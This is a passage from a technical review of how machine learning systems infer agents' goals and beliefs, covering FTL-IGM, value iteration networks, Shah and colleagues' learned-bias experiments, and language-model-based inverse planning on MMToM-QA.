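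The scenes contain only the agent and two objects, so a straight path is enough to reach the goal. The test shows some transfer of a goal to new layouts but, unlike the original *AGENT* trials, it can't show whether the generator would get past a wall.

### New movements, roads and surfaces

FTL-IGM also learned movements that are hard to describe in words. After training on 2,210 recordings of human motion, it received two or three recordings each of jumping jacks, chopping wood and breaststroke. Five volunteers watched videos that the model generated from new starting poses, and they recognized the intended action 80% of the time. The new starting poses were the final poses of the demonstrations, so this is a mild test of transfer.

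Driving was harder. The generator trained on highways, exits, merges and intersections, then received five demonstrations of a roundabout. The car completed the roundabout in 24% of 50 new trials and crashed in 32%.

In the last experiment, the researchers trained a robot arm on four tasks, including pushing a green circle to an orange triangle on a table. The arm succeeded at this task in 90% of trials. The researchers then put both objects on a book. With the old concept, the arm succeeded in only 15% of 20 trials and often pushed the book instead. With a new concept fitted to ten demonstrations on the book, it succeeded in 55%. Both concepts used the same generator, so the improvement must come from the new concept.

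But the goal hadn't changed, since the circle still had to reach the triangle. A planner would have kept the goal and recomputed the movement for a raised surface. The learned generator mostly failed to do this, so the researchers fitted a new value of the goal variable to demonstrations from the new scene. The 15% is therefore the better measure of how well the original value transferred. The new concept probably encodes something about how to push on a book, which the planner would compute in inverse planning. The roundabout concept may well also mix goal and procedure.

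### Help from a planner

FTL-IGM generates states rather than actions, so acting in a simulator or on a robot requires a way to move from one state to the next. In the navigation task, a simple rule pushes the agent toward the position predicted for five steps later. The model then makes a new prediction from where the agent ends up. The robot's planner only interpolates between the arm's current and predicted positions.

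The driving planner also simulates each possible action, rules out those that would cause a crash, and chooses among the ones that come closest to the predicted next state. Some of the 24% success rate is therefore due to the planner. The crash rate counts the crashes that still happen after the planner has rejected every action it could foresee causing one in the next step.

These planners don't solve the whole task, because the generator still has to supply the route. *Latent Diffusion Planning for Imitation Learning* (Xie, Rybkin and colleagues, 2025) divides the work similarly but learns both parts. A diffusion model predicts future states, and an inverse dynamics model computes the action that leads from one state to the next. The diffusion model can therefore learn from recordings without action labels, such as videos.

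### The baselines

The comparison methods show more about the goal variable than FTL-IGM's own scores do. Goal-conditioned behavior cloning uses the same labels and learns new concepts by the same kind of inversion. It differs in its generator, which predicts one state at a time from the concept and the current state.

The variational autoencoder (VAE), the type of network PECNet uses to sample endpoints, has a goal variable but no labels. Here the code z represents a whole sequence of states, and the decoder reconstructs that sequence from z and the starting state. To learn a new task, the researchers freeze the decoder and search for the z that best reproduces the demonstrations.

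Another baseline is a direct behavior model, a transformer that takes the demonstrations as input and predicts what comes next ("in-context" in the table). The last baseline gives FTL-IGM's generator an English description of the new task instead of demonstrations. The table gives the share of trials, and lower numbers are better in the last row.

| Test | FTL-IGM, best setting | Two concepts, learned weights | One concept, learned weight | Behavior cloning | VAE | In-context | Description |
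|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New relations | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.08 | – | 0.20 |
| Navigation, new layouts | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Roundabout, completed | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.00 | – |
| Roundabout, crashed | 0.32 | 0.32 | – | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.16 | – |

The best setting is the best of five ways to set the guidance weight, and it differs by domain. The researchers seem to have chosen it using the test results, so the column with learned weights is probably a fairer estimate. Like β in Baker's experiments, the guidance weight is awkward because its best value changes from one experiment to the next.

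Behavior cloning, given the same labels and inversion as FTL-IGM, did no better than chance at navigating new layouts. A labeled goal variable is therefore not enough if the generator can't use it in a new situation.

Netanyahu and colleagues attribute the failure to covariate shift, in which the model reaches states unlike those it trained on. A model that predicts one step at a time feeds each prediction into the next, so an early error makes later ones more likely. If each step had a 99% chance of staying in states similar to the training data, a sequence of 128 steps would do so only 28% of the time. FTL-IGM instead generates all 128 states together. The results fit this explanation, since behavior cloning did best on the shapes, where there is only one state to generate.

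However, the generators differ in other ways. Behavior cloning used a small deterministic network with one hidden layer. FTL-IGM used a more elaborate network designed for sequences, except on the shapes. FTL-IGM also had two concepts to fit, and with only one it scored 0.49 on new relations, below behavior cloning's 0.67. The comparison shows that the generator matters, but not which of its features matters most.

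The VAE's failure on new relations, where it scores 0.08, is the strongest evidence that labels matter. The researchers conclude that the VAE can capture a new concept but can't apply it from a new starting state, which they say "highlights the importance of concept representations in the pretrained data".

We can expect this because the VAE only has to reconstruct the sequence it has just encoded, so z can describe the path, such as "goes left". The VAE never has to use the same z in another layout. In contrast, the label "go to red object" is paired with some paths that go left and others that go right, so a generator that uses it has to find the red object in the starting state.

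The other results are less clear. The VAE completed as many roundabouts as FTL-IGM but crashed in 24 of 50 trials, compared with 16 for FTL-IGM, a gap that could partly be chance. In navigation, the VAE scored 0.60, compared with 0.67 for FTL-IGM with learned weights and 0.54 for FTL-IGM with one concept. With only five goals and standard errors of 0.05 to 0.07, these scores are hard to tell apart. The VAE also used a simpler network than FTL-IGM, so labels weren't the only difference. The paper doesn't compare the same diffusion model trained with and without labels, which would be a cleaner test.

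The description baseline shows that a generator can be capable of a behavior but often fail to produce it when given the correct label. For combinations of two familiar relations, 20% of the generator's arrangements were correct when it was given an English description, compared with 90% when the same generator was given concepts found by gradient descent.

This complicates setting a goal variable by hand to find out whether the variable or the generator caused a failure. If the description were used as the "true goal", the generator would look incapable, even though it succeeds with another value of the same variable.

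### Goal variables without labels

The VAE's poor results don't show that a useful goal variable needs labels. Mordatch (2018), in *Concept Learning with Energy-Based Models*, trained a network to infer concepts such as "between two blue objects" from five demonstrations, without naming any of them. The network computes an energy E(x, w), which is zero when event x fits concept code w and positive otherwise. (It also selects which objects the concept applies to, a part left out here.) Two searches by gradient descent then do the work:

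- Inferring the concept: w* = argmin_w Σ_i E(x_i, w), where the x_i are demonstrations.
- Producing a new event: x* = argmin_x E(x, w*).

Training here, unlike the VAE's, requires the code inferred from the demonstrations to work for a new event, often with a different arrangement or number of objects. A code for "goes left" would fail, so training favors one that describes what the events have in common.

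Labels are therefore one way to keep a variable's meaning the same across situations, and predicting a different example of the same concept is another. ToMnet is trained the second way, using some of an agent's episodes to predict another. Both methods still need some supervision, because the training data must group events by concept or episodes by agent.

Mordatch's results are mostly examples rather than accuracy figures, but one goes further than FTL-IGM by transferring a goal to a new body with new dynamics. He took the energy function learned from points moving on a plane and used it as the cost function for a planner that controlled a simulated robot arm. The arm reached the space between two blue objects in a new arrangement. The goal carried over because the planner worked out the movements, though Mordatch had to specify by hand how the two environments corresponded. He argues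 that an explicit generator couldn't transfer this way because it is tied to the domain it was trained in.

Behavior foundation models give the variable a meaning through rewards. These networks train on exploratory behavior without task labels, then adapt to a task by choosing a task vector z. Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar (2026), in *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, describe a common version, which learns two functions, F and B:

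z = E[B(s) r(s)]  and  Q(s,a) = F(s,a,z)·z

Here r(s) is the reward in state s, and Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in that state. As a simplified example, let B be (1,0) at a red object, (0,1) at a blue one and (0,0) elsewhere. A reward for reaching red then makes z point along the first coordinate. The value of an action depends on the first coordinate of F, which measures how much time the agent will spend at red afterward.

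Without a reward function, z can still be inferred from demonstrations by freezing all the weights and searching for the vector whose policy best imitates them. This method resembles FTL-IGM's inversion, but it takes seconds to minutes. *BFM-Zero* (2025) applies the approach to humanoid robots and describes the resulting space of task vectors as smooth and semantic, even though no one labeled the tasks.

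These models assume that the dynamics stay the same after training. Agrawal and colleagues address this by choosing the z that imitates best under the worst plausible change in dynamics, and they report much better results than with the standard method. As with the robot and the book, they adjust the goal variable to compensate for a generator that can't adapt. However, the resulting z describes both the task and a cautious way of doing it.

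### The limits of a frozen generator

Inversion can only find behavior that the generator can already produce. Netanyahu and colleagues assume that each new concept lies within the "landscape" of the training concepts, and the concepts they learned were relatively close to trained ones. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) gives a similar condition for task vectors, under which the policy is optimal for a new task if the inferred vector lies within the range used in training. The circle shows what can happen near the edge of that range. No one has worked out in theory which new concepts FTL-IGM can represent, so users have to find out by trying.

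Fitting two concepts widens the range, but the search isn't always reliable. With learned weights, one combination of two familiar relations reached only 32% accuracy, compared with an average of 75% for such combinations. One of its two concepts had captured both relations and the other neither. The researchers suggest that the weights can shrink to zero or grow without limit because the objective doesn't constrain them.

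Some recent robot systems also adapt the generator. *Steertuning Policies from a Few Human Videos* (2026) starts with a diffusion policy trained on 100 hours of human activity. Given five demonstrations of a new task, it updates the policy's weights for two minutes, then steers the policy's actions using the demonstration that most resembles the current scene. The adapted policy succeeded 71% of the time on 12 new tasks in 12 new environments. This is a much broader test than FTL-IGM's, but the demonstrations are specific to each task and the weights change, so the result doesn't show that an inferred goal can transfer by itself.

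*FlowDAgger* (2026) keeps a robot policy frozen and inverts it, but it recovers the random noise that would have produced an expert's movements. That noise describes a short stretch of movement, and there is no reason to expect it to remain valid in another scene. In the experiments, corrections based on an inaccurate inversion method lowered the success rate on an assembly task from 0.64 to 0.59.

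*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) instead keeps the explicit planner and Bayes' rule, and uses a vision-language model to propose what the demonstrator intended. Its planner can recompute the movements for any new scene it can handle.

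## Learned planners with an explicit reward

Unlike FTL-IGM's generator, a planner can recompute behavior for a new scene, because it runs an algorithm on whatever map it receives. Some networks have a planning algorithm built into their layers and learn only the details from data. Their goal variable is an explicit reward, a number for each position. Researchers can compare an inferred reward with the true one, which they can't do with ToMnet's character embedding.

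### Planning inside a network

Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, built a network around value iteration, the planning algorithm that ToMnet's goal-seeking agents used. Value iteration computes how good each state is by repeating two steps:

- Q_n(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V_n(s')
- V_(n+1)(s) = max_a Q_n(s,a)

R is the reward, P(s'|s,a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to s', and γ is a discount factor below 1. The first step computes an action's value as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. The second step sets each state's value to the value of its best action.

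Suppose an agent in the corridor receives a reward of 1 for stepping onto the red object, which ends the episode. All values start at 0 and γ is 0.9. Each round gives a nonzero value to one more square, starting with the one next to red. That square has a value of 1 after the first round, the next has a value of 0.9 after the second, and the square three steps from red has a value of 0.81 after the third. An agent on that square now has a reason to step toward red.

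On a grid, a convolutional layer can do the first step. It computes a new number for each square from the numbers in a small patch around it, using the same weights everywhere. In a value iteration network (VIN), these weights take the place of the discounted transition probabilities. The layer produces one map of values for each action, and the next layer keeps each square's largest value across the actions. The network repeats this pair of layers K times with the same weights.

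Another part of the VIN converts a picture of the maze into a reward map, and a final part converts the values at the agent's position into action probabilities. Every operation is differentiable, so the network can learn all its parameters by imitating recorded actions.

Tamar and colleagues trained VINs on shortest paths through random mazes with a marked goal, then tested them on new mazes. They compared the VINs with two convolutional networks that have no built-in planning. The table gives the percentage of test mazes in which each network's predicted steps led to the goal without hitting an obstacle.

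| Maze size | VIN | Convolutional network | Fully convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 99.6 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| 16 × 16 | 99.3 | 87.6 | 88.3 |
| 28 × 28 | 97.0 | 74.2 | 76.6 |

The VIN's advantage at completing whole paths grows with the size of the maze, but its advantage at predicting single steps doesn't. In the largest mazes, the VIN got 11% of steps wrong, compared with 9% for the fully convolutional network. Tamar and colleagues explain that the VIN makes its errors on less important parts of the path, while the other networks learn the easily predictable steps and fail on the path as a whole.

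Using the same weights in every round also improves performance. When each round had its own weights, success in the 16 × 16 mazes fell from 99.3% to 95.6%. With a fifth of the training data, the drop was larger, from 98.2% to 91.9%. Without shared weights, a network has to learn the same computation separately for each round, which takes more data.

A conventional planner can do better than a value iteration network (VIN). On overhead images of Mars, the VIN found a safe path in 84.8% of cases, compared with 90.3% for a planner that used a separately trained obstacle detector. The VIN had no labels showing where the obstacles were, so the comparison favors the planner.

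The test mazes came from the same random generator as the training mazes, so these results show transfer to new layouts but don't test transfer to new kinds of obstacles. The picture also shows the goal, so the network doesn't have to infer it.

The learned reward map is strongly positive at the goal and strongly negative at obstacles, so it represents more than the goal. This VIN uses the same transition weights on every square, so it can't represent a wall as blocking movement and instead represents it as a place to avoid. The resulting routes are good, but a literal reading of the map would suggest that the agent dislikes walls.

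### Why behavior doesn't determine the reward

An observer who infers a goal without a hand-specified planner has to learn the agent's planner and reward together. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behavior alone can't determine both. It defines a planner as any function from rewards to policies, and shows that for every policy π and every reward R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π.

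The proof takes one line: let p return π whatever the reward is.

In the corridor, an observer can't tell what an agent wants just from seeing it walk to red. The observer would normally conclude that the agent wants red and plans well, but a planner that walks to red under every reward produces the same behavior, so the agent might want blue, or nothing at all. Watching the agent in more corridors doesn't help, because even if the observer knew what it would do in every possible situation, a planner could produce that behavior under every reward.

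Other explanations fit the behavior equally well. One is a reward for whichever action the agent takes, combined with a planner that looks only one step ahead. Another is an agent that wants to avoid red but always chooses the worst action for its goal. In general, if planner p and reward R fit the behavior, then so do −p and −R, because −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, so the two signs cancel.

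Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here if simplicity means the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and reward. Describing a planner that ignores the reward takes little more than describing the policy, which any explanation has to do in some form. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also adds only a few instructions. They argue, but don't prove, that a realistic account of someone's biases is probably longer because it has to specify how strong each bias is.

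They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior, and that these assumptions can't be learned from observation.

The result matters less for prediction than for helping an agent. The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* calls such sets of preferences "prediction-identical" and compares them to two scientific theories that no data could tell apart, either of which would work for making predictions. Similarly, a planner and reward with both signs reversed predict the same actions as the originals in every new maze. But the sign matters when someone uses the inferred reward with a different planner. A robot that tried to help the agent by maximizing the reversed reward would do the opposite of what the agent wanted.

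An observer can infer more from an agent's behavior when the agent's goal is already known. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of an agent that wants to cure a patient and chooses between two treatments, where a hidden condition determines which one works. Suppose treatment A can work only if the condition is present and treatment B only if it is absent, and an experimenter gradually raises the probability that it is present. If the agent switches from B to A when the probability reaches 0.25, it must consider A three times as effective as B in the cases where each can work, since 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1.

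Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt that extends this method to recovering an agent's causal model of its environment. The theorem applies to agents that respond almost optimally to many such changes, in decisions that don't set off a chain of later consequences. Levine adds that recovering the goal and the model together is impossible without further assumptions.

### Learning a demonstrator's planner

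Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much a few assumptions help. They give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but an observer who assumes that the student overvalues immediate rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night. Shah and colleagues had a value iteration network (VIN) learn the planner from the behavior so that they wouldn't have to choose the right bias in advance.

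The planner f_θ, with weights θ, takes a maze w and a reward r and returns a policy. Training minimizes the difference between this policy and that of the demonstrator, the agent whose behavior the network observes. Gradient descent can adjust the weights, the reward or both.

Each assumption rules out some of the alternative explanations:

- The demonstrator plans in the same way in similar mazes. Shah and colleagues use one network for all mazes and penalize large weights to keep the planner simple. Since the rewards differ from maze to maze, a planner that ignored them would have to memorize a separate policy for each maze, which a simple planner can't do. Reversing both signs is still possible.
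- The demonstrator is close to optimal. This rules out the reversed signs, because a planner that seeks the worst outcome is far from optimal.
- The observer knows the demonstrator's reward in some of the mazes. This also rules out the reversed signs, since a reversed planner would predict the wrong behavior in those mazes, and it gives the network direct evidence about the demonstrator's biases.

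The reward also depends only on the agent's position, so it can't simply reward every action that the demonstrator took.

Both of their algorithms use the assumption about similar mazes, and each adds one of the other two assumptions. The known-reward algorithm trains the planner on mazes where it has both the reward and the policy. It then freezes the planner's weights and searches for the reward that best explains the demonstrator's policy in each remaining maze. FTL-IGM inverts its diffusion model in the same way.

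The near-optimal algorithm works without known rewards. It trains the planner to imitate simulated optimal agents, then uses this planner to initially estimate the demonstrator's rewards. Finally, it trains the planner and the reward estimates together, starting from the results of the first two steps. The planner can change to fit the demonstrator's biases, but it is unlikely to end up far from optimal.

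Starting training from the optimal planner's weights is a loose way to express an assumption, because their influence depends on how long training lasts and how large its steps are. In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), Shah agreed that a penalty for moving away from those weights would probably have been better.

### Twelve simulated demonstrators

Each maze was a random 14 × 14 gridworld with positive or negative rewards on seven squares, and a move could slip sideways. For each demonstrator, the algorithms received 8,000 demonstrations, each a complete policy for one maze. The known-reward algorithm used 7,000 of them, with their rewards, to train the planner and inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. The near-optimal algorithm received all 8,000 without rewards, plus 7,000 simulated policies from an optimal agent.

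Shah and colleagues simulated an optimal demonstrator and five biased ones:

- The naive demonstrator overvalues immediate rewards and doesn't expect to be tempted, so it may stop at a small reward on the way to a large one.
- The sophisticated demonstrator has the same bias but anticipates the temptation and takes a longer route around the small reward.
- The overconfident demonstrator underestimates the chance of slipping and walks close to squares with negative rewards.
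- The underconfident demonstrator overestimates that chance and makes unnecessary detours.
- The myopic demonstrator plans only a few steps ahead and goes to nearby rewards.

Each of the six also had a noisy version that chose its actions Boltzmann-rationally, which makes twelve demonstrators in all.

The score measures how useful the inferred reward is. It is the true reward that an optimal planner collects when it maximizes the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum possible true reward. Because the scoring always uses an optimal planner, an inferred reward that works only with the learned planner gets a low score.

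The comparison methods made fixed assumptions about the demonstrator. One used a value iteration network (VIN) trained to imitate optimal agents, and another used a VIN trained to imitate Boltzmann-rational agents. A third replaced the VIN with an exact planner, a differentiable version of value iteration. The table averages the scores for the noiseless and noisy demonstrators separately.

| Planner used to infer the reward | Six noiseless demonstrators | Six noisy demonstrators | All twelve |
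|---|---|---|---|
| VIN, known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| VIN, near-optimal start | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| VIN, assumes optimal | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| VIN, assumes Boltzmann-rational | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Exact planner | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

For the optimal demonstrator alone, the exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward, compared with 86.9% for the known-reward algorithm and 86.2% for the near-optimal algorithm. The appendix instead lists 88.5% for the near-optimal algorithm and 86.2% for a variant that trains the planner and rewards in turn. Approximate planning therefore reduced the recovered reward by about 10 percentage points, even though this demonstrator had no biases to learn.

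Part of this loss may come from the VIN's planning horizon, which Shah told Filan was probably too short to represent value iteration exactly. The network ran 10 rounds, but two squares in a 14 × 14 maze can be more than 20 steps apart.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the benefit of learning the demonstrator's biases. This is true for the noiseless demonstrators, where the exact planner did best by a wide margin. But across all twelve demonstrators, the exact planner did worse than both learned planners, because it recovered only 8.7% of the reward from two of the noisy demonstrators and about 48% from two others.

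This collapse more likely came from assuming that demonstrators rarely make mistakes than from exact planning, because the VIN that assumed optimal behavior also failed on the same four demonstrators, with scores of 7.0% to 52.8%. Baker and colleagues made their inverse planner Boltzmann-rational to avoid this problem. An exact planner with the right amount of noise might have beaten every method in the table, but Shah and colleagues didn't report one.

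The results are also weaker evidence for learning systematic biases than the averages suggest. The only difference between the near-optimal algorithm and the VIN that assumes optimal behavior is the near-optimal algorithm's final stage, which trains the planner and the rewards together. This stage raised the score on noisy demonstrators from 47.4% to 85.8%, but on the six noiseless ones, five of which were biased, it raised the score only from 86.6% to 87.0%. The algorithm seems to have learned mainly that some demonstrators are noisy.

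The strongest evidence for learning biases comes from the noisy versions of the naive and sophisticated demonstrators. The known-reward algorithm recovered about 99% of the reward from both, while the VIN that assumed Boltzmann-rational behavior recovered 77% and 75%. But the bias also changes the gaps between action values, which changes how random the behavior looks. The network may have learned this difference in randomness instead of the bias itself.

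These two demonstrators also account for the known-reward algorithm's lead over the near-optimal one. On the other ten, the near-optimal algorithm did slightly better on average. Shah had expected that knowing some of the rewards would help much more.

The biases may have mattered little because the score, Shah told Filan, depended mostly on identifying the square with the highest reward. A biased demonstrator that reaches this square by an odd route still reveals where it is. A score of 90% therefore doesn't mean that an algorithm recovered 90% of what the demonstrator cared about.

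### Accurate predictions from a worthless reward

Shah and colleagues also trained the planner and rewards together without first teaching the planner to be optimal. The inferred rewards were nearly useless, with an average score of 2.6%. When they trained the two in turn instead, the score was −3.9%.

The appendix reports how well each version predicted the demonstrator's actions after the walls had moved. The squares with rewards stayed in place, and each version used the planner and reward it had inferred. The table gives the results for the optimal demonstrator.

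| Version | Reward recovered (%) | Actions predicted after walls moved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Known rewards | 86.9 | 62.0 |
| Near-optimal start, trained together | 88.5 | 63.6 |
| From scratch, trained in turn | −4.2 | 63.0 |
| From scratch, trained together | 2.6 | 72.4 |
| Exact planner | 98.1 | 25.7 |

The version that predicted best inferred a nearly worthless reward. Training the planner and reward together from scratch gave the most accurate predictions for all twelve demonstrators, not only the optimal one. Choosing among these models by their predictions in new layouts would therefore favor the one whose reward should not be trusted.

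A meaningless reward can produce good predictions because training only requires the planner and reward to give the right actions in combination. If nothing ties the planner to ordinary planning, the numbers in the reward map can become a code that works only with that planner. For example, the planner might treat a particular pattern of numbers as the destination, while an optimal planner would go to the largest number and end up in the wrong place.

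Reversed signs are an unlikely explanation. If some training runs had found the true reward and others its negative, scores would vary widely between runs, but the reported margin of error over ten runs is only 3.7 points. The rewards therefore look arbitrary, and Shah also described them that way to Filan.

The first condition for transfer, that the goal variable keeps its meaning, therefore needs a qualification. A variable can keep its meaning for the generator it was trained with and have none for any other planner. That is enough to predict behavior in mazes the generator can handle, but not if the dynamics change and someone wants to carry the goal over to a new planner, as Mordatch did with his robot arm.

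One reason to be careful with these numbers is that mazes often have more than one optimal action. If a reward is three squares up and three squares to the right on open floor, both "up" and "right" are correct, and even a perfect model of the agent's goal predicts its choice only about half the time. Another is that a version could gain accuracy by learning how the demonstrator breaks ties, which is unrelated to the demonstrator's goal.

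This test is also easier than the one that swaps the objects in the corridor, because the rewards stayed in place. A reward map that amounts to "head for the upper left" still works after the walls change. The test doesn't show whether the private code would still have worked if the rewards had moved too.

The exact planner's 25.7% prediction accuracy is hard to understand. The planner recovered almost all of the reward, and ties alone shouldn't bring its accuracy so close to the 20% expected from guessing among five actions. Shah and colleagues don't explain the figure, so it isn't enough to conclude that a correct goal makes predictions worse.

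It is also odd that the 2.6% score and its margin of error are the same for all twelve demonstrators. The reward maps may have barely changed from their starting values, but that would make it hard to explain how the network predicted so well. The table may also contain a mistake. The version trained in turn is better evidence because its scores differ between demonstrators. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted actions about as well as the versions that recovered 87% to 89% of the reward.

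### Replacing one module at a time

In Shah's experiments, the reward and the planner could compensate for each other's errors. Researchers can avoid this by starting with a working hand-written observer and replacing one part at a time with a network. Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda did this in *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task*, using a game based on experiments with chimpanzees.

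In the game, someone hides a large and a small treat in two of five boxes and sometimes moves them. The player must choose the box with the best treat that a dominant opponent will leave. The opponent goes to the box where it believes the large treat is, or looks for the small treat if it never saw the large one. A barrier sometimes blocks the opponent's view, so it may not know about a treat or may believe one is still in its old box. The player sees everything and has to work out what the opponent believes.

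Networks trained on the whole task had trouble with unfamiliar beliefs. *Standoff* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2024) found that a recurrent network reached at least 97% accuracy on the kinds of trials it was trained on. On other kinds, it did well if the best choice followed the same pattern as in training and poorly otherwise. These results don't show which part of the reasoning failed.

The modular observer has separate modules for seeing the treats, detecting when the opponent's view is blocked, working out what each player believes, and choosing a box. It was always right when every module used hand-written rules. Michelson and colleagues then replaced individual modules with small networks. Each network learned only from whether the player's final choice was correct, with no labels for what the opponent saw or believed.

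The networks trained on progressively wider sets of trials. The narrowest set had no opponent, the next added opponents that had seen everything, and the third added simple cases in which the opponent hadn't seen one or both treats. The hardest test contained the remaining cases, including all those in which the opponent had a false belief. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

Some replacements generalized much better than others:

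- The module that tracks the treats the player sees did well on every test, even after the narrowest training.
- The modules for the treats the opponent sees and for what the opponent believes also handled the hardest test, but only after training on simple cases of an uninformed opponent.
- The module that detects when the opponent's view is blocked did worst. It scored between 40% and 52% on the hardest test after training on the simpler sets.
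- The module for the player's own beliefs scored 88%, although the treats had moved in the same ways during training.

The failure on blocked views is surprising because the task seems simple. The network only has to detect a barrier at each of five moments, and the remaining rules handle the other steps. Most modules exceeded 98% when the training data included every kind of trial, so the networks could usually represent the right rule. The module for blocked views probably learned an easier cue that gave the right answers on the narrower data, as with the shortcuts in AGENT and BIB.

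Michelson and colleagues tried to fix this by sharing weights between the player's modules and the corresponding modules for the opponent. They based this on simulation theory, the idea that people understand others by imagining themselves in the other person's position. Sharing weights didn't consistently help. One difficulty is that the player sees every move, so its experience contains no false beliefs. Randomly hiding parts of the game from the player during training didn't reliably help either.

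This method gives a clearer diagnosis than the scores on AGENT, where ToMnet-G and BIPaCK differed in almost every component. However, the hidden variable in this game is largely belief. The opponent always prefers the large treat, and in most of the tests a hand-written rule already contains this preference. The boxes and rules also stay the same, so only the states of knowledge are new. Testing a goal variable in the same way would require opponents that want different things, with separate modules for inferring what each one wants and predicting how it will get it.

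## Language models inside inverse planning

Michelson and colleagues replaced hand-written modules with small networks that had to learn everything from the game. A large language model has already learned from text how people usually behave in kitchens and restaurants, so it may be able to serve as such a module with little further training. Several systems keep explicit goals and beliefs and apply Bayes' rule to them, but use a language model for parts that Baker and colleagues wrote by hand. The language model may supply the list of candidate goals, the probability of an action given a goal and a belief, the choice of variables, or the description of the environment.

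The goal variable in these systems is usually a phrase such as "wants the wine". The phrase means the same thing in every kitchen, so the first condition for transfer is easy to meet. Whether the second is met depends on what turns the goal into predicted actions. Most of the systems use the language model for this, but one still uses a planner.

### Action probabilities from a language model

MMToM-QA, a benchmark that Jin and colleagues released in 2024, tests whether a model can infer what someone believes and wants. It has 134 videos from a household simulator, with text descriptions. In each video, a person takes about 36 actions while searching an apartment for an object. Half of the 600 two-choice questions are about the person's beliefs, and half are about their goal.

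Jin and colleagues also built BIP-ALM, which takes its candidate goals from the question. It converts the video and text into a symbolic record of states and actions, and a fine-tuned language model, π_LM, estimates how probable each action is:

P(g,b_t|s,a) ∝ P(g) P(b_0) Π_τ π_LM(a_τ|g,b_τ) P(b_τ|b_(τ−1),s_τ)

Here g is the goal and b_τ is the person's belief at step τ about where things are. The last factor updates this belief as the person looks into containers.

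Suppose a woman wants either an apple or wine, with a prior probability of 0.5 each. She opens the fridge, sees an apple, closes the fridge and opens a cabinet. The language model assigns opening the fridge a probability of 0.5 if she wants the apple and 0.3 if she wants wine. It assigns opening the cabinet a probability of 0.02 if she wants the apple and 0.4 if she wants wine. The probability for the apple is low because she has just seen one in the fridge. Multiplying the probabilities of the two actions gives 0.01 for the apple and 0.12 for wine. The equal priors cancel, so P(wine) = 0.12/(0.01 + 0.12) = 0.92.

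Nobody had to write down a map of the kitchen or how much effort each step takes. But Bayes' rule can't correct a bad estimate. If the language model's estimate didn't account for what she saw in the fridge and was 0.3 instead of 0.02, P(wine) would fall to 0.12/0.27 = 0.44, and the system would choose the apple.

*Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) lists scores on the text version of the benchmark. GPT-4, asked directly, got 48% of the questions right. It got only 2.7% right on goal questions in which the person's belief had changed during the search. Guessing would get about 50%, so some cue must have led it to the wrong answer almost every time. With GPT-J, a much smaller model with 6 billion parameters, BIP-ALM scored 72% overall and 31% on these questions.

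This doesn't show that the structure alone made the difference, because GPT-J had additional training on household episodes and GPT-4 didn't. Zhang and colleagues better separate the effects of structure and training. Their system, the scalable Bayesian planner, keeps BIP-ALM's structure but varies the language model. The table gives its percent accuracy on MMToM-QA when it receives both video and text.

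| Model that estimates action probabilities | No household training | Fine-tuned on household data | Guided by a fine-tuned small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 65.2 | 75.7 | – |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 66.6 | 71.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 69.4 | – | 81.3 |

Making the model fifty times larger added only 4 points, while fine-tuning the smallest one added 10. Without household training, even the largest model correctly answered only 21% of the goal questions with a changed belief. The system had explicit goals and beliefs and combined them correctly, so the action probabilities must have been badly wrong.

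The last column shows a way to avoid fine-tuning a very large model. The researchers fine-tune a small model and apply the resulting change to the large one:

π(a) ∝ π_large(a) · π_tuned(a)/π_untuned(a)

Suppose the large model gives the cabinet a probability of 0.4 and the fridge 0.6. If fine-tuning has raised the small model's probability for the cabinet from 0.3 to 0.6 and lowered its probability for the fridge from 0.7 to 0.4, the guided probabilities are 0.70 for the cabinet and 0.30 for the fridge.

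Zhang and colleagues also tested five settings that were absent from the training data, including ancient Egypt, outer space and a medieval castle. The guided 405-billion-parameter model scored about 80% in all of them, compared with 81% in the apartment. This is limited evidence of good transfer, because the new settings were no harder than the apartment: the untrained 70-billion-parameter model did slightly better in them. They may differ from the apartment more in vocabulary than in how people have to search.

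### A separate estimate for each hypothesis

LAIP, the method in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, also has the language model write the list of hypotheses. For each hypothesis, a separate call to the model estimates how likely each action would be if that hypothesis were true, and ordinary code then applies Bayes' rule.

One test resembles the food-truck scenes of Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues. An agent passes an open Chinese restaurant, reaches a room from which it can see that the Japanese restaurant is closed, then goes back and eats Chinese food. The obvious explanation is that it prefers Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican. This ranking was among 20 hypotheses GPT-4o had written, and LAIP gave it a probability of 48%. GPT-4o gave it 1% when asked directly and 12% when told to reason step by step. Two other prompting methods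 raised the probability that the agent preferred Chinese food, which it ended up eating.

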